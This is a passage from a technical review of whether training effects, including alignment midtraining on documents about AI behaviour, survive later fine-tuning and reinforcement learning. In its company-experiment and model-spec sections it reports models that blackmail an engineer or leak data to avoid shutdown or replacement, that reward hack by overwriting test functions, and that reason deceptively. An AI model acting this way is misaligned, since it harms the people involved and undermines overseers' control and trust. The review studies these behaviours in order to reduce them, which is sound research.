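The two networks perform equally well after post-training, but the one with early exposure ends the final stage with a lower loss. This result depends on stopping post-training when both networks have the same loss. If post-training ran to its optimum, both networks would reach 3 on the shared feature. The one with early exposure would be better immediately, with a loss of 0 instead of 0.25, and both would worsen by the same amount in the final stage. In the experiments, post-training did run until the loss stopped improving, yet the immediate difference was tiny. The linear model plausibly explains the better retention but doesn't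 reproduce the whole pattern.

### How early to add scarce data

The previous section's advice to add specialist data as early in pretraining as possible comes from experiments that fine-tuned models on the same subject. They are better evidence of how well a model can eventually perform on that subject than of whether it keeps what it learned early when fine-tuned on a different one. The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens came from a specialist dataset of about 300 million tokens, repeated as needed. They then fine-tuned every model on that dataset, tuned the learning rate, and stopped when the loss on unseen specialist text began to rise.

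| Specialist data | Reduction in final loss | Pretraining needed to match the ordinary model | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-weight model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 57% | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 64% | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 71% | 23% |

On proofs, the 1-billion-weight model beat an ordinarily pretrained model three times its size, even though the reductions in loss look small. Accuracy on related exam questions rose by up to 6 percentage points in maths and 4 in music. Every model could train on the specialist data until doing so stopped helping, so these results support a higher limit on performance, at least when no more specialist text is available.

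The likely reason is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. A model trained only on a small dataset overfits within a few passes. When the same text is a small part of a varied mix, the model can train on it dozens of times before overfitting. With music data at 5% of the mix, the models had trained on it about 33 times before fine-tuning, yet they overfitted less than models first trained on it during fine-tuning.

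Repetition still helps only up to a point, so the best share depends on the length of pretraining. For music, 10% worked best in runs of less than 30 billion tokens, but 2% had overtaken 5% by about 280 billion. The best time to start also depends on the size of the dataset. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding it at 1% during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than adding any share from the beginning. This was true even compared with the smallest early share, 0.1% of 200 billion tokens, which gave the model the same total of 200 million tokens of music, counting repeats. With a dataset of 3 million tokens, the model overfitted even with the late start.

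### Sharpness-aware midtraining

Developers can also make abilities more durable without changing the data. According to the curvature account of forgetting, a given change to the weights does less damage if the loss rises gently around them. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that steers the weights towards such flat regions.

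Ordinary training moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers the loss at θ. SAM first takes a small step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss most steeply. It works out the slope there, returns to θ, and uses that slope for the actual update:

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here η is the learning rate. The aim is a low loss both at θ and at the worst point within a distance ρ of it. Suppose the loss at distance w from the bottom of a valley is ½hw², with h = 1 in a flat valley and h = 100 in a steep one. Both valleys have zero loss at the bottom, so the ordinary training loss does not favour either. With ρ = 0.05, the highest loss within that distance of the bottom is 0.00125 in the flat valley and 0.125 in the steep one, so SAM favours the flat one.

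Each SAM update requires two slope calculations, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Watts and colleagues therefore used SAM only in midtraining. They took a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 checkpoint that had been trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion tokens of the usual midtraining data, once with the standard optimiser and once with SAM. The two models averaged 43.2 and 42.9, respectively, on ten general benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both models on several datasets, compared them at matched fine-tuning loss, and measured how far each model's average had fallen below 43.2.

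The SAM model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on MetaMath (a dataset of maths problems), 22% less after fine-tuning on another maths dataset, and 35% less after fine-tuning on Tülu 3. The evidence for music is unclear, because Watts and colleagues describe the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets in their results but say in their conclusion that it did not forget less after music training.

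An average over ten tests can also depend heavily on one of them. When Watts and colleagues reduced the precision of both models' weights to 4 bits, the SAM model's average fell by 40% less than the standard model's. About 80% of this advantage came from GSM8K, on which the SAM model scored 35.2 and the standard model 21.6. On the other nine tests together, the SAM model's fall was only about 17% smaller. The average for the fine-tuning experiments also includes GSM8K, and maths training may raise GSM8K scores, so that average can mix new learning with forgetting.

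Experiments with smaller models strengthen the evidence for the general effect. In models with 60 million weights, using SAM throughout pretraining reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on code by 80%. The advantage grew as pretraining increased from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens, because the ordinary models became more fragile, as Springer and colleagues had found. SAM also helped when the researchers compared models with the same pretraining loss, so its benefit did not come only from slower learning.

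Raising the peak learning rate or shortening the period of lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining had a similar effect in the small models and took less compute. Both changes could reduce forgetting even at settings that made the base model slightly worse. Watts and colleagues confirmed that SAM and higher learning rates left the loss flatter in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. They did not test preference training or reinforcement learning.

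### Relearning

The researchers ended each experiment after testing what the model had lost, so none of the experiments measured relearning. The closest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who found that models pretrained without text on hazardous biology resisted direct training on it far longer than models with post-training safeguards.

But the safeguards probably suppressed the knowledge while leaving most of it in the weights, so further training only had to restore access to it, not reteach it. A more direct test would be to take Feng and colleagues' models after the chemistry stage, train them on music again, and count how many tokens each needed to return to its earlier loss on music. The test should also include a model that had never trained on music, since some of the speed would come from the new training data alone.

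### Reasoning data and the claim of a higher ceiling

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, made the strongest claim about ceilings. They pretrained four models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. One model used only a general corpus, which already contained some maths and code. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with worked answers, mostly in maths, science and programming. The first of these three used a large and varied dataset, the second used a small set of carefully selected answers with long reasoning, and the third used both.

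The researchers report that the advantage of early reasoning data grew at every later stage and reached about 19 points after SFT and reinforcement learning. They conclude that later training cannot make up for the absence of that early data. However, they used different tests at different stages, and their average after SFT combined results from several fine-tuning datasets. The comparison below uses only tests they gave at both the start and the end of the process, and averages each pair.

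| Tests | Reasoning data in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH-500 | None | 47.2 | 77.9 |
| | Combined dataset | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| MMLU and MMLU-Pro | None | 47.1 | 38.9 |
| | Combined dataset | 54.5 | 64.9 |

On the maths tests, the lead fell from 25 points to 12, a retention of 0.48, though 88% of the difference survived when measured in log-odds. On the academic tests, the lead grew from 7 points to 26, partly because the model without reasoning data got worse. That model scored 41 on MMLU and 37 on MMLU-Pro, although MMLU-Pro is harder and has more wrong answers per question. The similar scores suggest it often failed to give a usable answer, so the gap may overstate the difference in knowledge. Both comparisons are approximate because the base models had worked examples in their prompts.

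The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to isolate, because the researchers gave the same eight tests before and after it. The model with the combined dataset led by 20.8 points after SFT and by 18.7 after reinforcement learning, a retention of 0.90. Reinforcement learning changed each model's average by less than 2 points, so it wasn't a severe test of whether the lead would last.

Akter and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning data for the model without early reasoning data to see whether it could catch up. Its average rose to 34.0, from 29.9 with what appears to be the ordinary amount of the same data. The models with early reasoning data still scored higher, from 37.3 for the weakest to 51.0 for the strongest. But those models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, and doubling the fine-tuning data did not give the other model the same total. Its score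 was also still rising when the data doubled. The result therefore shows that catching up would take more than twice the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show whether a larger amount would be enough.

The base model averaged 64.1 with or without the selected answers added to the large dataset. After SFT, the model with the addition scored 51.0 and the one without it 46.7. This could be a latent difference, but SFT used the same selected answers, so the benefit may come from repeating those particular examples, as in the experiments with scarce data. It might disappear if SFT used different examples of the same quality.

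The choice of SFT data could also hide most of what a model had learned in pretraining. After Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the model pretrained on the large dataset on the same data, it averaged only 28.4 on maths. When they used only the examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens, it averaged 61.0. The first version probably scored lower because it had learned to write shorter answers, with less room to work through a problem, so its score doesn't mean that the model had lost its ability in maths.

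*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports a similar comparison for agents. The researchers trained some models to imitate expert demonstrations and others on the results of their own actions, then gave all of them the same reinforcement learning. The models that had learned from their own actions finished higher on three benchmarks. During reinforcement learning, their lead grew on one household task and narrowed in some other cases, but never reversed. The researchers describe this as a higher ceiling, but longer training might have eliminated the lead where it was still narrowing.

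## Company experiments that add reinforcement learning

Tice and colleagues stopped after DPO, so their models did not go through the reinforcement learning (RL) that companies use to train reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have since applied RL to models trained on documents about AI behaviour. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the documents had little consistent effect on tests that did not resemble them. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the effect of its documents lasted. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compare the two results in *It's Just a Small Weapon* and say it is unclear whether such training survives further RL.

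### OpenAI's test on an o4-mini-sized model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on the same number of misaligned ones. Each set came to about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. A third copy skipped this stage.

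All three models then went through SFT and RLVR on maths, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect. The finished models scored about the same on GPQA and competitive programming, so general ability probably doesn't explain the differences below.

| Tests | Aligned against misaligned documents | Against no documents |
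|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, article questions | Aligned clearly better | Aligned better, misaligned worse |
| Multiple choice, textbook questions | Aligned better, smaller gap | Same order, smaller gaps |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, split on two | Both equal or better on all seven |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

The multiple-choice questions come from the original study, and the article questions are the closest to the documents. The gaps between the three models were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned action far more often. According to OpenAI's summary, effects on questions close to the documents tended to disappear with reasoning training, but its detailed results show a clear difference between the three models. The score of the model trained on misaligned documents rose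 during RL and then fell again, so the gap may have narrowed temporarily without closing.

The chat tests included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models and deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations. The two sets of documents had clearly different effects on only two tests. Models trained on the aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, while those trained on the misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs involving human well-being.

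In the agentic tests, the models could break rules covertly or cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The model trained on aligned documents behaved best on the tests of collusion between agents and log falsification, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents.

Alignment improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, although the model was rewarded only for its work on technical problems. OpenAI concludes that additional RL mattered more than the documents did, except on the multiple-choice tests.

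### Tice's reading of the same results

Cameron Tice, the first author of the original study, gives more weight to what persisted. Differences between the models lasted through an o4-mini level of RLVR on the multiple-choice questions and on chat tests, without reducing capability. The benefit in chat was most visible early in RL. Tice also points to gains on a few of the scheming tests that the documents had targeted more directly.

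Tice accepts that the gains did not extend across the agentic tests, and takes this as some evidence that generalising from descriptions to agentic settings is harder for models. But the team made the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question, and Tice expects better documents to have a larger effect. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the original study, has since written that alignment pretraining is clearly not a universal solution once a model goes through production post-training.

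Much of the disagreement comes from which models each side compares. Let A, M and B be a test's alignment scores with aligned documents, misaligned documents and no documents. Two effects can then be separated:

$$\text{direction}=\frac{A-M}{2},\qquad \text{topic}=\frac{A+M}{2}-B$$

The aligned version's lead over the version without documents, A − B, is the sum of the direction effect and the topic effect. In a hypothetical chat test with A = 80, M = 78 and B = 70, the direction effect is 1 point and the topic effect is 9. OpenAI is sceptical because the direction effect is small, so it hardly mattered what the AI in the documents chose to do. Tice is optimistic because of A − B, since a developer who adds the aligned documents gets a better model whichever effect is responsible. Both readings are reasonable, but they concern different questions about survival.

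### The salience hypothesis

According to OpenAI, one possible reason misaligned documents sometimes helped is that any document about alignment failures makes those failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour from RL more efficiently. Tice likewise thinks that most of the effect came from salience, rather than from giving the model a particular character. This is plausible because each document explains why the AI avoided the alternative action, so both sets describe both choices.

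The experiment with 4chan posts is a precedent, because toxic pretraining text made that model easier to detoxify. But that model later received training against toxicity, whereas OpenAI's RL contained no safety rewards. OpenAI's model would have had to learn better conduct from maths and code, which requires more generalisation.

OpenAI's experiment also lacks a control that would separate salience from other effects of extra training. The model trained without the documents received no additional text, so part of the benefit could come from training on 340 million tokens of synthetic prose, whatever the subject. Training another copy on unrelated documents would settle this. OpenAI notes that documents about AI safety might also make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, in which case its higher scores would be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

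Salience also can't explain the multiple-choice results, because the two sets of documents pushed the model in opposite directions. This difference in direction seems to have survived RL on tests that closely resembled the documents, while on less similar tests, mostly the effect of training on the topic at all remained.

### Anthropic's constitution documents

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from a model's use of blackmail in a fictional scenario. The model, working as an email agent, learns that it faces shutdown and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of attempts, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter post on the same work.

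Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is the main reason the model misbehaved in agentic settings, where it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. As partial support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it was called Claude than when it had another name.

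To change those expectations, the researchers generated documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and act. Many were written as blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration gives its reasons. None of the stories targeted blackmail. The researchers trained base models on this material, then gave the models a small amount of general chat training.

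The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues measured this after the chat training but before RL, so the effect had already survived a short round of SFT. A different mixture of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60% to 25%, and results kept improving as the corpus grew, up to 350 million tokens. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone significantly reduced misalignment.

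They then ran RL on a model of the size Anthropic calls Haiku, its smallest class, from four starting points.

| Constitution documents | SFT before RL |
|---|---|
| No | General chat and agentic tasks, with a little safety data |
| Yes | The same general data |
| Yes | High-quality examples focused on harmlessness |
| Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

The two versions with general SFT data are the only pair whose sole difference is the documents. The RL tasks targeted harmlessness because the researchers expected such tasks to reduce misalignment most.

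Anthropic reports in the shorter post that the models that were more aligned before RL remained so throughout it. This held in the blackmail scenario and similar scenarios, on questions about the constitution, and in an automated audit that scored both bad and admirable behaviour. In the version without documents, misalignment in the blackmail-type scenarios fell only slightly and levelled off early.

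Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the documents' effect survived RL and interacted positively with it. The lasting lead supports the first conclusion. A positive interaction would require the lead to grow, and they don't state in the written results whether or by how much it grew.

RL improved the model without documents only slightly, so this is also a mild test of whether the documents' effect on blackmail survives. Suppose RL had lowered a blackmail rate of 65% to 60%. In the ideal theory of preference training, the same reward would lower a rate of 19% to about 16%, leaving 44 points of the original 46-point difference. Retention would then be 0.96, mainly because RL had changed so little.

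Results from Anthropic's released models cannot fill this gap. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation, but Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like those in it. From Opus 4.5 onwards, the company applied the new methods together, so those models' scores don't show the separate effect of the documents either.

### An earlier test with documents about reward hacking

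Anthropic had seen much weaker persistence in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants. They used a 150-million-token set of documents describing Claude as a model that always does this when it can, and a 92-million-token set describing it as a model that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking.

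As expected, a Haiku base model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after three passes through the pro-hacking documents and fell to 2.9% after three passes through the anti-hacking ones. The researchers then gave separate copies of the trained models production-like SFT or RL for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

Either kind of training removed most of the severe effects. After a light form of RL that rewarded only the format of answers, the pro-hacking model had tried to overwrite the function that tested its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the control. Production-like training brought this to zero or within the margin of error. It also removed the increase in deception, except in one RL variant, where 1.5% of responses contained deceptive reasoning, compared with 0.1% for the control. Attempts to overwrite the test function were rare to begin with, so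 their disappearance is weak evidence that training removed the tendency.

Milder effects lasted longer. Models trained on anti-hacking documents still hacked less after RL, but not after SFT. Models trained on pro-hacking documents hacked slightly more after either RL or SFT, though some of these increases may be chance. Hu, Wright and colleagues suggest that RL preserved more because it trains on the model's own answers, which agrees with the theory that SFT overwrites more. They also expect that applying both stages in sequence, as real pipelines do, would remove more than either alone.

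They also found a difference between the models that did not show until RL. After SFT for helpfulness alone, all the models rarely reasoned about how to maximise reward. They then ran RL on tasks that rewarded hacks as well as honest solutions. Every model began to hack more, but the one trained on pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others.

This study also gives a reason to doubt that salience always helps. In the largest of the other models tested, both sets of documents made reasoning about reward more common before post-training, even the set meant to discourage reward hacking. It rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the pro-hacking documents and to 2.2% with the anti-hacking ones. The smaller rise may come from anti-hacking documents that argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

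### Why OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

Both companies found that aligned documents reduced blackmail in models that had been through RL, but they differ on how far the benefit extends. OpenAI's chat tests included a lightly adapted version of the same blackmail scenario. In that test, the model trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents, and training on documents gave a substantial advantage over training on none.

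The companies' results may differ because of what their documents said. Quantity is an unlikely explanation, because both companies used over 300 million tokens. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs making a choice in a high-stakes situation. Anthropic's explained Claude's principles at length, and the researchers had a model rewrite and score each document before using it. Such explanations may matter, because Anthropic found in separate work that documents giving different reasons for the same preferences can change what a model learns from identical fine-tuning.

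The evidence on which documents work best is inconsistent. Stories about admirable AI characters had comparatively little effect in Tice and colleagues' midtraining experiments, while Anthropic's stories worked well even though they didn't resemble the test.

Experience at a third company suggests that small choices in the training recipe can determine whether the method works. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its supposed traits and then on matching chats, without RL. The documents improved behaviour on most tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Early versions could name the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. OpenAI tried only one set of documents, so its weak results may reflect that set more than the method.

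Anthropic's RL rewarded the harmless behaviour its documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical questions. This difference might explain why their results disagree, if technical RL weakened the documents' effect. But in OpenAI's experiment, the model trained without the documents also became better behaved on most chat tests. The documents' advantage may therefore have shrunk partly because this control model improved, as with the invented chemistry textbooks at the start.

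The blackmail results fit this explanation. Blackmail was the only chat test on which RL did not improve OpenAI's models, and in Anthropic's experiment RL hardly improved the model trained without documents. In both cases, the models trained on documents kept a clear advantage. The results on the human well-being benchmark fit less well, because models trained on documents also had a substantial advantage there, even though scores rose during RL.

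Neither company tested RL that rewards behaviour the documents warn against. Geodesic Research criticises Anthropic's experiment for this, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that encourage it. Two later studies give reasons for caution. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a midtrained motivation influenced a model's choices much less after RL than after SFT. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping this would prevent broader misalignment when the model learned to hack. The model endorsed the documents' view, but after RL on exploitable coding tasks it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

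The two companies' tests differed in how much improvement they could show. A blackmail rate of 65% left much room for improvement, whereas OpenAI's models already chose the aligned action on most multiple-choice questions, which limited how large a gap the documents could produce. OpenAI also averaged over varied agentic tests, including some that had little to do with the documents, such as the impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's questions about the constitution were much closer to its training text. But its automated audit was broader, so the choice of tests probably explains only part of the disagreement between the companies' results.

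OpenAI measured the effect of documents on models that had no safety training. Anthropic's models had some safety training in SFT and much more in RL, and Tice and colleagues' models had it in SFT and DPO. Documents may work mainly by helping a model generalise from safety examples. If so, OpenAI removed the training that makes them useful.

Safety data can also be effective without documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model with ordinary RL plus a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than a control with the same amount of RL.

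Kutasov and colleagues got a similarly large effect from SFT. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of chats in which Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas, and its average misalignment rate in three scenarios that tempt it to misbehave fell from 22% to about 1%. When they skipped having Claude rewrite the responses to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. They report that the benefits of documents, chats and varied RL tasks add up, but documents might add less to a pipeline whose other safety data are already as good as these chats.

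Of the four explanations, the RL tasks and the added safety data seem the most important, because they determine how much the control improves without documents. The companies' experiments cannot separate their effects, since Anthropic's harmlessness RL was also safety training. A direct test would train copies of one base model on each company's documents, then give every version either technical RL or harmlessness RL, with and without safety examples in SFT.

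### What the companies did not release

Outside researchers cannot train the companies' own models further to look for latent differences, because neither company released the trained models. Neither released its RL tasks either, and both show their RL results as charts, without the tables of scores needed to calculate retention. OpenAI's documents were already public, and Anthropic published many of the prompts it used to generate its own. Hu, Wright and colleagues shared more of their data in 2025, releasing both complete sets of documents.

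OpenAI trained each version once, so some of the smaller differences between its models could be due to chance. RL results can vary a good deal between runs. When Jose and Stastny repeated RL four times on their document-trained model, its overall misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55.

Geodesic Research has begun an open version of these experiments, mostly on Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters and roughly the abilities of o4-mini. The researchers plan to reproduce the midtraining and SFT stages, then apply the kind of agentic RL used in production to see which starting points make the model less likely to become misaligned.

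## Later training that contradicts earlier training

Training on documents can determine what a model learns from later examples that have more than one possible explanation. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* using two model specs, which are descriptions of how a model should behave and why. In both specs, the model prefers some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributes this to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American culture.

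The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same chats about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that received the documents and general instruction tuning, but no cheese chats, showed these values less strongly.

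The cheese chats are *ambiguous* about the earlier change because a model with either value would give the same answers. Later data are *unrelated* if they have no bearing on the difference between the changed model and its control, as with programming exercises here. They are *contradictory* if they reward an answer that the change discouraged, such as a recommendation to buy the most expensive cheese. If the coverage argument is right, contradictory data should overwrite the change, while unrelated or ambiguous data should mostly leave it intact.

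Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models and tested whether the chats really strengthened the documents' effect. If T is how strongly a model expresses the value, the test is

$$I=\big[T_{\text{docs, cheese}}-T_{\text{no docs, cheese}}\big]-\big[T_{\text{docs, no cheese}}-T_{\text{no docs, no cheese}}\big]$$

A positive I means that the gap between the changed model and its control is wider with the cheese chats than without them. Of the 12 results (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, I was +0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability. The documents often shifted a model's values even without the cheese chats, so the evidence that the documents changed what models learned from the chats is weaker than the original result suggests. The replication trained each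 version only once and had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring.

### Model specs and agents

Li and colleagues also tried a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained two Qwen models, each with 32 billion weights, first on documents about the spec and then on short chats in which an assistant follows it. They tested the models in a setting much less like a chat, similar to Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The model was an email agent facing replacement, and it could prevent the replacement by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

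| Model | Original assistant | Chats with written reasoning, no documents | Documents and chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of harmful actions. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said that these models had already been instruction-tuned before they were trained on the documents, because the team wanted to test the method on production models. The results therefore show how training on the documents affects later fine-tuning, but not whether a change to a base model survives all of post-training.

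The documents' advantage also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. When the chats included written reasoning, Qwen3 trained on the documents needed about a tenth as many to reach the same misalignment rate as the version without them. With the largest numbers of chats, however, the version without documents also came close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the method might add little to heavy reasoning post-training, though the test had become too easy to separate the models. The gap closed because the version without documents improved, so the result is not evidence that fine-tuning overwrote the documents' effect.

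In a harder test, Baines and colleagues replaced some of the spec-following chat responses with responses that violated the spec. Replacing 2% of the responses raised Qwen2.5's misalignment rate from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The gap between the two narrowed only from 38 to 34 percentage points, but in log-odds just 57% of it remained. When 20% of the responses violated the spec, the model with the documents reached 67%, the same rate as the original assistant.

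The original study reported greater robustness to contradictory chats, but the model with documents in that comparison started at about 50% misalignment, which left it little room to get worse. Baines and colleagues measured only 3% misalignment in the released version of what should have been the same model.

### Charter and Coin

In the Qwen experiment, the other 98% of the chats still supported the spec. Baines and colleagues designed their main experiment, called Dispatch, so that nothing in the later data would support the earlier change. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. It can follow the Charter, a set of rules about skill, workload and fair turns but not price, or the Coin motive, which is to choose the cheapest crew.

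One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the Charter. A second copy was trained on documents about dispatchers that minimise cost, and a control copy on ordinary midtraining text. All three then went through general instruction tuning and supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 dispatch problems.

In one problem, the voyage had a difficulty of 4 and needed three sailors for five days. Only one crew, Kest, met the Charter's requirement, with a skill of 5. Kest was also the cheapest, quoting 405 coins in total, while the next crew quoted 510. Both motives therefore favoured Kest, the right answer, so choosing it would not show which motive was behind the choice. If Kest had charged 40 coins a day per sailor instead of 20, it would have quoted 705 coins, and the Coin motive would have favoured the other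 crew.

The table gives the percentage of choices that followed the Charter on test problems where the two motives led to different crews.

| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour Charter | All favour Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 | 98 |
| None (control) | 37 | 5 | 77 | 98 |
| Coin | 5 | 0* | 38 | 92 |

\* The model gave no readable answer on 38% of these problems.

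Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with conflicting ones lowered the Charter model's rate from 90% to 13% and the control's from 37% to 5%. The Charter model's lead over the control fell from 53 points to 8, or 15% of the original lead (38% if measured in log-odds). The conflicting examples therefore removed most of the documents' effect, but possibly not all of it.

Baines and colleagues say that conflicting examples reversed the preference in both directions, but their full results support this only for the Charter model. When 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, the Coin model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's crew (46% against 38%).

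A simple calculation helps explain how 164 examples could outweigh 190 million tokens. Suppose the documents made the Charter motive a million times as likely as the Coin motive, and each conflicting example is twice as probable under Coin. Twenty such examples would cancel Charter's advantage, because 2²⁰ is about a million, while any number of ambiguous examples would leave it unchanged. Neural networks don't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows that the 2% figure is misleading, because all of the fine-tuning examples that could distinguish the two motives favoured Coin.

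Most of the documents' effect also disappeared in both the Charter and Coin models when 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured Coin and the rest were ambiguous.

Using a billion tokens of documents instead of 190 million raised the Charter model's rate after the conflicting examples by only 4 points, to 17%. In Gemma 3 27B, the Charter model ended at 5%, below its control's 10%. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance, since nearly every figure comes from one training run. The four Gemma 3 27B controls, which differed in how much ordinary text they received, scored between 26% and 43% after the same ambiguous examples.

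The conflicting examples also made the Charter model more sensitive to price. After training on them, it followed the Charter much less often as the cost of doing so rose, whereas after ambiguous fine-tuning it kept following the Charter despite the rising cost.

### Endorsing rules without following them

The Charter model that had mostly switched to cheap crews still answered questions like a supporter of the Charter. Baines and colleagues compared it with the version fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples. The two scored about equally on a quiz about the Charter's clauses and recited about as many clauses when asked how they would choose a crew. They also made similar choices in everyday questions where a rule conflicted with profit, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier when a fairness policy favours another.

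Testing the model in conversation would therefore have shown that the earlier change had survived, even though it was mostly gone on the task itself. The fine-tuning examples covered assignments, not questions about the Charter, so SFT did not directly train the model to change its answers to those questions. Telling Gemma 3 27B to follow the Charter also made no significant difference to the behaviour unless the prompt listed the rules.

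Reinforcement learning produced a similar split. Baines and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B and grafting, which adds the weight changes from midtraining to a finished assistant. They rewarded the model for choosing the right crew on ambiguous problems. Without written reasoning, every version ended up choosing the cheaper crew in a small majority of cases, and the Charter documents raised Charter choices by only 8%. Baines and colleagues report a gain of 34% after SFT, but the figures in their full results are 40% for the Charter model and 20% for the control, so the contrast with reinforcement learning may be smaller than it seems.

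Even so, this result is the opposite of what we would expect if reinforcement learning preserved earlier changes better than SFT. This may be because, when both motives lead to the same reward, reinforcement learning strengthens whichever method the model already uses most reliably to find the right crew. Adding up quotes may be easier than applying several rules in order without writing anything down. Anthropic's documents kept their effect through reinforcement learning, but in that case the reward favoured the harmlessness that the documents described.

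When the model could reason in writing, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one after it. The Charter model often used the rules to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

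### Rules that the examples left out

A developer cannot demonstrate every behaviour in post-training, so it matters whether documents can teach the rest. Two of the Charter's seven clauses for choosing a crew never determined the answer in the fine-tuning examples. One disqualifies crews that have done three voyages in a week, and the other breaks ties in favour of crews with more recorded deferrals. The fine-tuning data therefore demonstrated neither clause, even when every example supported the Charter.

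After such fine-tuning, GLM followed the two clauses missing from the examples 53% of the time with the Charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents. The documents thus had some effect on the two missing clauses, but it was far from reliable.

Part of that effect came from worked examples in the documents. The gain shrank in both models when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that applied the two clauses to particular cases with documents that described the clauses in general terms. A related experiment on Gemma 3 12B removed worked examples of every clause. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model trained on the usual documents followed the Charter on 65% of problems, compared with 37% for the model trained on descriptions alone and 22% for the control.

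The filter was imperfect, since one of the published "descriptive" documents still compares a crew with three deferrals to a crew with one and states which should go first. Truly abstract descriptions might have worked even less well. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of demonstrations from the effect of concrete detail, which a description could also provide.

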